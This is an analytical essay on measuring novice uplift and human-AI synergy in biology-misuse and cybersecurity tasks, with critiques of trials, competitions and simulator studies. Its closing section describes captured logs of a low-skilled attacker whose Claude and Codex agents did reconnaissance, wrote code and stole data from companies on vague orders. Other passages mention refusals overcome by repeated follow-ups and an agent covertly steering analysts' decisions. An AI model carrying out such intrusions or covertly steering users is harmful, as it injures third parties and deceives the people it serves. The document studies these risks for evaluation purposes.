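No people took part in these sessions. GPT-4.1 played the human in the main experiments. Four human reviewers checked whether 79 of the scenarios were realistic and well constructed, and 91% of those passed. The reviewers did not compare the simulated humans' behaviour with that of real people.

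Wu and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the choice of simulator. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 15% of the time alone and 27% to 40% of the time with a simulated human, a gain of 12 to 25 points depending on which of four models played the human. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer.

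Agreement among simulators doesn't show that they resemble people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The simulated customers were more polite, packed more details into each message, and tended to change their approach quietly when the agent went wrong, where a real customer might complain. However, Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on hard ones.

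An error of this size would be serious for the stand-in comparison because it would affect only the novice's side. The stand-in is a script, so researchers can run it exactly as defined. If a simulated novice inflated the agent's success rate by 14 points, a true difference of 6 points would appear to be 20, the same as the invented novice's.

Novices may be especially hard to simulate, because the model has to behave as if it lacked knowledge that it has. HAS-BENCH's coding tasks include a simulated "novice implementer", who is passive and says little. Success rates in coding varied by 22 points across the three characters a model could play. But the instructions for these characters change how the simulated person talks, and the model can still program. When asked whether a piece of code looks right, it may identify a mistake that a real novice would have approved. When Zhou and colleagues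 instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to those people fell. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. To measure what novices contribute, those people would have to be novices in the domain of the task.

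## How do novice-alone, agent-alone and combined results separate the contributions?

Few researchers have rerun sessions with a stand-in. Most experiments with real people compare group averages instead, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that they include at least three conditions:

1. People do the task without AI, using web search and the other resources they would normally have.
2. The AI does the same task by itself.
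3. People do the task with the AI, through the interface they would use in real life.

H, A and HA are the average performance in the novice-alone, agent-alone and combined conditions. The *uplift ratio*, U = HA/H, compares people who have the AI with people who don't. The *synergy ratio*, S = HA/max(H, A), compares people who have the AI with whichever does better alone, people or the AI.

In the invented exercise, U = 0.80/0.05 = 16. If we count the agent with the scripted stand-in as the AI alone, S = 0.80/0.60 = 1.33. Novices do 16 times as well with the agent as without it, but only a third better than the agent does with the stand-in.

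U depends heavily on how often people succeed alone. If the novices had solved the exercise 1% of the time instead of 5%, U would have been 80, although they would have been no more capable with the agent. If none of them had solved it, U would have been infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign that the AI has given someone a capability they lacked. In a small study, U can easily be infinite by chance, because 20 novices who each have a 5% chance of success will all fail 36% of the time.

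S is easier to interpret. Novices seldom outperform a capable AI, so an S above 1 usually means they contributed something the AI lacked. An S near 1 means they made no difference on average. They may have passed on the AI's work unchanged, or their good and bad interventions may have cancelled out. There may also have been little room to improve, since S can't exceed about 1.05 if the AI succeeds 95% of the time alone. An S below 1 means the pair did worse than the AI would have done alone.

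### Why two arms are not enough

Without the AI-alone condition, a study would give the same results in all three of these cases:

| Novice alone | Novice with agent | Agent alone | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 16 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 16 | 0.84 |

The novices in the first row are skilled partners, those in the second could be relaying the agent's answers, and those in the third are making the agent perform worse. Yet most research uses only two arms. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks. They give uplift ratios for five of these, ranging from 0.94 to 2.5, but no synergy ratios.

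The gap is just as wide in research on harmless tasks. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to meta-analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Only 171 of the results, about 9%, came with a measurement of the AI alone. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Some of that shortfall may be an artefact, because when two averages are noisy and close together, the higher one is probably a little too high by luck.

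S also differs from d, which compares the novice and the stand-in from the same opening request. In most three-arm studies, the researchers write a complete prompt for the AI, while participants write their own. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time from the researchers' prompt but only 60% of the time from the novices' requests, and the novices' later messages raise this to 80%. Then S is 0.89, which suggests that the novices hindered the agent, although d is +0.20. A fourth arm, in which the stand-in takes over from the novices' opening requests, would show that those requests lowered the success rate and the novices' later messages raised it.

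### What logs add to the averages

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used conversation logs to find out where people lost value. They gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action. People who used one of three chat models were less likely to name a relevant condition than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. They also did far worse than the models alone, so U and S were both below 1. The conversations show that the loss happened in two stages:

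| Stage | How often a relevant condition appeared |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 95% |
| Conversation between the person and the model | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Person's final answer | Less than 35% |

The first loss arose partly because people left out necessary information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The second loss arose because people didn't use correct suggestions they had received. The models named about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. In people's final lists, 39% of the conditions were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. A fuller opening message would reduce the first loss but might not reduce the second much.

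Logs are also useful when S is close to 1, because they can show how that result came about. If S is exactly 1 across 100 sessions, every novice could have submitted the agent's answer unchanged, which adds nothing and needs no skill. It could also be that 20 novices fixed a wrong answer and 20 spoiled a right one, in which case it is worth studying how the first 20 helped.

Logs cannot replace the comparison, however. *Pando* (2026), a paper on methods for working out how AI models reach their answers, lists all 22 human inputs to a research agent that worked for 25.5 hours. None of them pointed the agent towards any of its nine breakthroughs. Four restarted it after interruptions, and one encouraged it to try an idea it had already set aside, which turned out not to help. But the most consequential input was a nudge to try radical approaches, which came when the agent was stuck making small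 changes. It contained no technical idea, and the agent devised the successful approach itself. The log doesn't show whether it would have escaped without the nudge. (The people here were researchers, not novices.)

### Novices and biology questions

Zhang and colleagues measured novices alone, AI alone and the two combined, though not equally well. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to misuse. Ten had mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English or film, and answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long coding or design task, either with or without AI. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The longest task allowed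 13 hours.

All the participants counted as novices based on what they reported about themselves. This screening may have been imperfect, since one participant's published notes mention past laboratory work.

The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than controls, is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy was about 5% for controls and just over 17% for novices with AI, so U is about 3.4. Novices with AI scored higher than controls on seven of the eight task sets, and the two groups did about equally well on the other, a long virology design task.

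Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them:

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) | 0.51 |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) | 0.70 |
| Work with human pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 1.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult general questions) | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | 1.32 |

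The last column equals S if the models also outscored the novices without AI. Its values range from a large loss to a sizeable gain, so it would be misleading to claim that novices helped or hindered the models overall.

### Were the conditions comparable?

The comparison with the best model puts the novices at a disadvantage because they had to choose models without knowing which was best. Researchers can identify the best model once they have marked the answers. Participants spread their messages over many models, and the most popular, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third. A fairer benchmark would be the models' average score, weighted by how much participants used each one.

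Other differences favoured the novices. They had web access and up to an hour and a half for most questions, or four hours for Humanity's Last Exam, whereas the models had no such session for the fixed questions. The Humanity's Last Exam set had only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early because a few participants found questions from it posted in full online. This set gives the clearest sign that novices improved on the models, but it is also the one where they were most likely to have seen answers elsewhere.

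The virology design task is barely usable for measuring S. The researchers gave participants the key scientific paper but left the models to find it. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero, which lowered the models' average for reasons unrelated to ability. For one part of the task, the participants' instructions accidentally omitted a section worth three of the ten marks, so the researchers marked people out of seven and models out of ten.

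Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets with expert results. This comparison also needs care because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most of the task sets.

These problems affect the comparison between novices with and without AI less, because both groups worked under similar rules, so the evidence for uplift is stronger than the evidence for negative synergy. But on the molecular biology questions, the gap is so wide that the choice of model alone seems unlikely to explain it.

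### How the novices lost value

The novices' notes suggest that many didn't know when to trust the models. About 83% reported checking the models' output, 81% had asked for direct answers, and 52% were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models went with better scores. Novices who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may replace a right answer after checking it. Their confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since novices with AI scored only about 45% on average when they said they were 100% confident.

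These behaviours come mainly from a language model's coding of what participants wrote about their work. The platform recorded their chats, apart from those with one research tool, but the coding didn't use them. We therefore know that people said they had checked an answer, not whether they did or whether the check made it better. Silence is even weaker evidence. The widely quoted finding that 89.6% of participants had no difficulty with the models' safeguards means only that their notes did not mention any. (The percentages also can't be shares of 57 people or fewer. They fit a total of 77, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once.)

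An analyst could resolve much of this from the chat records by checking, as Bean and colleagues did, whether a correct answer to each question appeared in the conversation and whether the participant then submitted it. That would separate novices who never obtained the right answer from those who obtained it but did not submit it.

### A live hacking competition

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, did analyse the chats. (This is not the Tang group that studied breakdowns in coding sessions.) They ran a 24-hour university competition with 17 new challenges of the same kind as the invented exercise. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, and 22 of those had little or no security expertise. Participants could consult a chat assistant running on Claude models, and the researchers collected 2,299 messages from 38 participants.

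People delegated far more than they had expected to. Before the competition, 80% said they would work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Lower-scoring teams handed over larger pieces of work as the competition went on. Higher-scoring teams delegated whole challenges early, perhaps to collect the easy points, and then gave the assistant smaller, more specific tasks.

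People with more AI experience wrote better prompts and got better results. Experienced users succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear, compared with 27% for inexperienced users. Among people with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise, 91% solved several challenges, whereas 85% of those with neither solved at most one. These results do not show that skill with AI can replace knowledge of security, because the researchers measured AI expertise by asking how many security challenges people had previously solved with AI. The experienced users had therefore already practised this kind of task.

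Among the lowest-scoring teams with the least knowledge, 23% of requests to solve a whole challenge led to another request to solve the same one, usually with no new information. Tang and colleagues call this "answer shopping" and compare it to playing a slot machine. They say it succeeded only 13% of the time, but their appendix defines the 13% as the share of cases that ended in failure, so the figure is unreliable. Some novices did better by asking questions. One participant used the assistant to learn what they needed for each challenge and finished second among the players with no security experience.

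The assistant usually decided what to do next. A researcher coded about 1,900 instances of the assistant leading and just over 200 of the person leading. Half of the assistant's total were next steps it offered unprompted, which may reflect the way chat models end their replies. Without those, the assistant still led nearly five times as often as the person. People typically returned the result of a suggested command within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands. The researcher also counted 340 simple approvals and 407 messages that contained a command's output with little or no comment. A script connected to the computer could have sent most of these messages. An expert who read a selection of the chats concluded that people were often just an interface between the assistant and the computer.

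### Agents against people with a chatbot

Tang and colleagues also gave the challenges to 12 autonomous configurations, made by combining four agent programs with three Claude models. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $96.32 ($95.32 on a later page of the paper). Another tied for third. The worst scored 300, so the agents' success depended heavily on the program and the model.

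We can't calculate S from this result, because the agents could run commands, install tools and try each challenge up to three times, while the participants' assistant could only suggest commands for them to run. The gap between their results therefore combines the effect of removing the person with the effect of adding tools. We can't calculate U either, because the researchers didn't bar any group from using AI. In a separate contest at a university in November 2025, the system in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) beat every human team, scoring 215 points to the best team's 205. Nobody entered a team of people working with that system, so this contest doesn't separate the contributions either.

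In a follow-up that came closer to a fair test, the developers of the best agent worked with it on the five challenges it had failed. They solved two of them, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the competition. On one of the two, a person with relevant experience told the agent to stop trying to fix a program that couldn't run in its environment, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it look more widely through the code. Only some of that help required knowledge of security.

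Dividing 5,700 by 4,900 gives an S of 1.16, but this probably overstates the people's contribution. They revisited only the failures, so they could not turn a success into a failure, and the agent didn't get the same number of extra attempts alone. The people were also the agent's developers, so the result is evidence that skilled people could still help a strong agent in late 2025, but not that a novice could have.

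### A bottleneck, or little left to add?

People sometimes do worse with an AI than the AI does alone, and there are two common explanations. One is that people hold the AI back by describing the task badly, pursuing dead ends and discarding good answers, and that better agents will remove the problem by needing less from them. The other is that the tasks leave little for a person to contribute. For example, a multiple-choice question contains everything needed to answer it, so a novice has no information that the model lacks.

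The second explanation can account for an S of 1, but not for one of 0.51. A person with nothing to add could still submit the model's answer and match its score. If novices using the model score half as well as it does alone, they must be losing some of its performance, unless the comparison is unfair. The molecular biology results are therefore evidence of a bottleneck, even though those questions also left novices with little to contribute.

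The two explanations are connected, because a stronger AI makes it harder for a person to do more good than harm. Suppose that the AI is right with probability A, and that the person corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of its right ones. Then

HA = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)c,

and the pair beats the AI only if c/s is greater than A/(1 − A). When the AI is right 60% of the time, the person's rate of correcting wrong answers must be more than 1.5 times their rate of spoiling right ones. When it is right 95% of the time, the correction rate must be more than 19 times as high. A novice who spoils just 2% of right answers would then have to correct over 38% of the wrong ones to be of any use.

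Some evidence from medicine is consistent with this. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) also treats synergy as depending on how well people and AI correct each other's errors. Across seven clinical datasets, it found a "dominance trap" where the AI already performed well. If the same novices similarly do more harm when they work with better agents, improving the agent won't remove the bottleneck unless people also interfere less.

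Feedback might help people learn to work better with an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 earlier studies and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants learned whether their answers had been right. When the AI explained its advice, synergy was positive with such feedback and negative without it. Hacking challenges provide this feedback automatically because the site accepts or rejects each answer, but biology questions don't, so novices working on them may have had little chance to discover that their corrections were making the answers worse.

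In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI outperformed people mainly on tasks that involved making a decision, while the two performed about equally well on tasks that involved creating something. Synergy was also higher when people and AI handled different parts of the work. These are exploratory comparisons between experiments, so they may reflect other differences between them. But they suggest that a benchmark of fixed questions is poorly suited to detecting human contributions, and that its average shouldn't be applied to longer projects in which someone has to choose a target or obtain missing information.

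Researchers could help separate the explanations by adding an arm in which novices submit the model's final answer unchanged, while the other novices can edit it. If the first group did better, editing would be what limits the results. If both groups fell equally far short of the model alone, the problem would probably be how they described the task.

### How far the results apply to current agents

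*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one particular combination of model, task and users. The novices in the biology study and the players in the competition used models from 2025 or earlier, mostly through a chat window, and the people given medical scenarios used even older models. The sizes of U and S in these studies are therefore very weak evidence about a novice with an agent in late 2026.

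The ways people lost value are more likely to carry over to agents, but not all will. A novice can still leave a requirement out of the opening request or reject a good result. But they no longer need to copy commands and paste back the output, which was much of what the competition's players did. RAND's tests of Claude Code on challenges that had defeated people using chatbots also suggest that scores from chat studies are too low for agents.

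Skilled people still make important decisions when they work with recent agents. *Atria Dawn* (2026) examined 769 task records from 56 people who were developing an AI model. Agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. The participants judged that about a third of the tasks they completed with AI would have been infeasible without it, which is a rough, self-reported measure of uplift. The study had no arm in which the agents worked alone, so S remains unknown even for experts.

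## What changes when a novice directs an agent instead of consulting a chatbot?

RAND's two studies come closest to comparing a chatbot with an agent, because both used the same security challenges. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned the first. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues asked 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, to attempt three *attack chains*. Each chain was a series of questions that led through a complete simulated attack. Half the participants could consult chatbots running on models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

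On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more, since their estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant. The sample was small enough to explain the lack of significance. If half the participants were novices and all of them attempted the chain, each arm had about 39 novices. By a rough calculation, the margin of error could then be as large as 22 points on the difference between the arms among novices, and 31 points on the gap between the two groups' gains.

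The chatbots helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to carry on, but did not make them better at every step. Such help adds little to the chance of finishing. For example, a novice with a 40% chance of getting through each of five steps has a 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or 1%, chance of completing the chain. A chatbot that raises the chance to 80% on the first two steps brings the total to only 4%, whereas an agent with a 95% chance at every step would finish 77% of the time.

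Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI access got at least one, and 40% of them had to follow up three or more times.

### When the agent carries out the steps

The trial's participants had eight hours for the challenges. In RAND's re-test, Sperisen and colleagues found that Claude Code, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, needed less than an hour for each challenge. The whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers wrote prompts with no real security content and otherwise did little except work around programs that had stopped responding.

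The coding scheme counts working around a hung process as technical help, though it usually takes only common sense. The stand-in might still have failed to provide that help, because an agent waiting for a frozen command has neither stopped nor asked for anything. The stand-in would send nothing, and the session could stall indefinitely. Compared with this stand-in, the researchers were essential to any session in which a program froze for good. But a slightly better script could cancel any command that had run for ten minutes and then type "continue", though it would sometimes cancel a slow command that was making progress. An expert might know which commands take a long time, but a novice would probably do no better than this script.

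A study could settle this by running both scripts. At RAND's prices, 80 runs of the whole set would cost less than $1,600 per script, far less than recruiting people. Each run would have to start from a clean copy of the test system, because in the re-test one model used progress that another had made.

Because RAND's researchers directed the agent themselves, the re-test doesn't show how well novices would have done. A prompt without security knowledge can still be clear and complete, and someone who has run a trial on these challenges knows what a finished solution looks like. Novices may write worse prompts, as many players did in the competition Tang and colleagues studied. They may also give up before they start, because some non-technical people would find installing Claude Code daunting, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge.

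The model changed along with the interface, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from letting the AI run commands and how much came from using a model several months newer.

### Do less skilled people gain less from agents?

The headline of IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (March 2026) seems to contradict RAND. The article reported on NeuroGrid, a three-day contest that the security training company Hack The Box ran in November 2025. Of the teams that attempted at least one of its 36 challenges, 958 were all human and 120 used AI agents under human oversight.

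The word "hinders" rests on a figure for speed. In a press release, Hack The Box (2026) said that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The fuller figures in Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* suggest that weaker teams gained more in challenges solved, while stronger teams gained more in speed:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
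|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Slower solving is also compatible with help. Hack The Box timed only the teams that solved a challenge. Suppose that ten teams would solve a challenge in one hour without an agent, and that agents allow ten weaker teams to solve it in three hours. The typical time doubles from one hour to two, although nobody has become slower. (Even the overall direction depends on the kind of average. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says that AI teams were marginally slower across all solving teams, whereas the table uses medians, and a few very slow teams could account for both results.)

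We can learn little about novices from either column. Hack The Box ranked teams by their contest results, without measuring what the members knew beforehand, and its "early career" group consists of all the teams. The solve-rate advantage also falls partly because of how it is scored, since nobody can solve more than 1.2 times as many challenges as a team that has solved 30 of the 36.

Whether AI teams had a larger advantage on the "very easy" or the "easy" challenges also depends on whether we measure it as a difference or a ratio. On the "very easy" challenges, AI teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%, a difference of 23.5 percentage points. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, which is a smaller difference but a larger ratio.

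One pattern does match RAND's trial. Among the AI teams, 87 of 120 solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Among teams that had solved something, the report gives average solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a much smaller advantage than the 3.2-fold difference across all teams. Much of the benefit may therefore have been in getting a first result. However, the press release describes the 16% as the rate for top human-only teams, so I wouldn't rely heavily on this comparison.

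*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) studied a single beginner much more closely. An undergraduate with no hacking experience used an agent framework called CAI, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, and solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national competition. Compared with the average self-reported results of 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges, the student was faster on two challenges, slower on the other three, and made about two to nine times as many attempts at each. The student reported that the main obstacle before the study had been not knowing where to begin, and that the framework helped by giving an overview and a structure, which is another example of onboarding.

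On one challenge, the student took seven hours, compared with an average of less than two, partly because the framework could not operate a debugging tool properly and the student had to do a calculation by hand. The stand-in could not have made this takeover. But the student was not a typical novice. They had about six years' experience operating and engineering computer systems, had taken a university course in security, had practised on other challenges earlier in the study, and were one of the paper's two authors. The comparison group is also weak, because only four people gave results for each of the two hardest challenges, and most of the 29 had used AI in their own work.

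### Selection, difficulty and model date

Self-selection affects the contests more than RAND's trial, because RAND decided at random who could use AI, while NeuroGrid's teams decided for themselves. In a later Hack The Box event, held in 2026, only 54 teams had accounts for agents, but 17 of those teams finished in the top 25 and 33 in the top 100, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Strong teams had adopted agents more readily, so simply comparing teams with and without agents would attribute to the agents skill that the people already had. If the same was true in 2025, self-selection could explain some of the elite AI teams' speed. It can't explain why RAND's agent succeeded where the trial's participants had failed, because random assignment had removed that kind of selection from the trial.

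A user's skill can show only on challenges hard enough that the agent needs help. RAND's agent solved every challenge, which left the user almost nothing to add. In NeuroGrid, the best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges, while the best human-only team solved all of them, including three that no AI team solved. RAND's challenges also had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders to future tests. How much a novice could contribute against a defender is unknown.

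The kind of task also matters, because users can see whether their answer is right in a security exercise but not in most work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used the same agent on the same hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to divide the task into parts and check the agent's work. The researchers did not assign participants to delegate, so other differences between participants may explain these results. Still, a novice who would do well on RAND's challenges might do badly on work where nothing rejects a wrong answer.

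The evidence is most direct for the effect of a model's release date. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. Agents got further with each generation of models, and also with more computing power, which the operator can buy without any technical skill. Even RAND's re-test is now dated. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten AISI's most difficult simulated network.

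Old transcripts support the same conclusion. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which had found no significant uplift. In one task, participants first had to choose materials at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI arm as choosing correctly. But many had requested several materials, only some of them right, and according to their notebooks just 29 used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded (41%), compared with 21% of the original 56. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, although the 29 may also have been more capable than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the 2025 models made important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and performed much worse when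 given poor prompts.

If newer models need less from a prompt, the difference between RAND's researchers and real novices may be shrinking. But that remains a guess, because none of these studies fills the cell that matters most:

| | Models from 2025 or earlier | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a chatbot | RAND's trial | None |
| People with an agent | NeuroGrid's AI teams; the Austrian student | RAND's researchers, but no novices |

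The left-hand column suggests that an agent alone was not enough. In NeuroGrid, 33 of the 120 AI teams solved nothing, and the student's agent failed one challenge after ten hours. The comparison with RAND is rough, because some of those teams may have barely tried and their challenges differed from RAND's. I think the newer models probably account for much of RAND's result, but only a trial that varies the model and the interface separately could show how much.

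Trials that randomly assign novices to an agent are rare, if any exist. The nearest recent design is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot with researchers rather than novices, run by an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Changing the model can therefore greatly affect results even when the task and the time allowed stay the same. The same design would work with novices, and adding a chatbot arm for each model would provide the missing comparison between directing an agent and consulting a chatbot.

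### What logs revealed at three levels of autonomy

Random assignment settles who gets an agent, but people in the same arm can use it in very different ways. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, describe a student competition across North America, India, and the Middle East and North Africa that tried to keep these ways apart. Teams declared a level of autonomy for their solutions and had to submit matching records. In the main 2025 contest, 22 teams made valid submissions:

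| Level of autonomy | Required records | Teams | Average solved, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Full conversation logs | 17 | 2.7 |
| Autonomous agent | Unaltered logs of the agent's actions, and its code | 2 | 5.5 |
| Hybrid | Both kinds of log, with clear hand-offs | 3 | 7.7 |

Only five teams used agents, so the averages are weak evidence that autonomy helps. Xi and colleagues also warn that teams with more security experience probably tended to choose more autonomous approaches.

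The organisers found eight invalid submissions over two years, and Xi and colleagues describe two patterns among them. In one, the log contained several sensible steps, but the program then printed an answer it had never worked out, so the judges could not tell where the answer came from. In the other, a person had given a supposedly autonomous agent the key steps of the solution, so anyone who looked only at the final answer would have credited the agent with that person's knowledge. In a study of novices, the first pattern could hide outside help, and the second could make an agent seem not to need a skilled user.

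"Human in the loop" turned out to be a poor description of what many people did. Xi and colleagues had a language model classify 48 conversations from that group. In 29 of them, the model was leading the problem-solving while the person mainly asked for answers or next steps, and these conversations lasted fewer than two rounds on average. Only seven were collaborative, with an average of about ten rounds, and in just one did the person lead. Two human reviewers agreed with the classification in 12 of the 15 conversations they checked. (People at this level ran tools by hand, so a short conversation doesn't prove that they did little work.)

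The competition also had a category for beginners, in which all 18 teams built their own agents and made valid submissions. This suggests that novices can set up an agent if they have support, but these teams had considerable support. They had five weeks, live demonstrations and guided walkthroughs, and the organisers chose five challenges that they knew ChatGPT could solve.

### What an agent-assisted arm should record

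Researchers running a trial of novices with agents should measure what participants know about the field before the trial begins, rather than infer their skill from the results. They should also count everyone assigned to the agent arm, including people who never get the agent running. If 20 of 100 novices give up during installation and 72 of the other 80 succeed, the success rate is 72% for novices given an agent and 90% for novices who managed to start one. Both rates are useful, but only the first reflects failures during installation.

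For each session, the researchers should keep the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Who installed and configured the agent, and any instructions already in place | Separating the novice's work from the researchers' |
| The novice's opening request, word for word | Starting the stand-in from the same request |
| Versions of the model and agent software, permission settings and spending limit | Comparing sessions fairly, and repeating them later |
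| A copy of the test system at the start and before each intervention | Ruling out progress left by an earlier run, and replaying a session from any intervention |
| Every human input, with its time, label and content, and whether the agent asked for it | Distinguishing security knowledge from common sense |
| Each hung process, how long it lasted and what the person did | Checking whether a timer could have done the same |
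| The person's active time, separate from the agent's running time | Telling close supervision from a long wait |
| Anything the person did in other windows or with other AI tools | Finding takeovers and outside help |
| The result of each step in the task, as well as the final result | Separating help with starting from help with finishing |

Interviews can add to these records but can't replace them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 experienced data analysts worked with an agent that, unknown to them, favoured one of two defensible options at each of several decisions. A coin toss determined which one. The analysts followed the agent's preference 86% of the time on questions of method, yet only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. Novices have less knowledge to help them resist a suggestion, and may be no better at noticing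 where it came from. If a novice says afterwards that changing the approach was their own idea, researchers should check the agent's earlier messages for that idea before crediting it to the novice.

The agent arm also needs two comparison arms that start from the novices' own opening requests, one using the ordinary stand-in and the other using the script that cancels frozen commands after a set time. Suppose that novices succeed in 85% of sessions, the ordinary stand-in in 60% and the script in 80%. The novices are then an essential component by the definition used here, with a d of 0.25, but a timer could replace four-fifths of what they add. A chatbot arm using the same model would show how much the change of interface contributed.

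## What do captured logs of real attackers show?

Real attackers have accidentally supplied session logs of people with little skill directing agents against real targets. These logs provide some of the evidence that trials have not. We can't calculate d from them because nobody ran the same attacks with a stand-in for the attacker, but they do show which parts of the work the attackers did themselves.

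### The OALABS case

The security research group OALABS published the most detailed public case in June 2026, in *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. An attacker had taken over a server and was using it to attack other organisations. The server's owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, and gave the copy to OALABS. The attacker had run the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the server, so the directory contained full session logs, including the prompts, the tool calls and the models' reasoning. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions and evidence of breaches at at least 14 companies.

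The attacker's orders were often vague. One, "recon this", left Claude to work out how to examine the target. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, OALABS found that Claude often filled in the gaps, from researching targets to writing code and collecting data, and so supplied "much of the structure and technical execution". VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* says the human provided targets, goals, credentials and prompts.

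We can apply the coding scheme to the few inputs that are public:

| Human input | Label | Content |
|---|---|---|
| "Recon this" | Opening request, or goal reformulation if it added a task to a session already under way | Common sense, plus a word of jargon |
| Asked whether an attacker could take control of a server, before the agent wrote its report | Steering message | A little domain knowledge |
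| Asked what the stolen data might be worth | Opening request or goal reformulation | Common sense |

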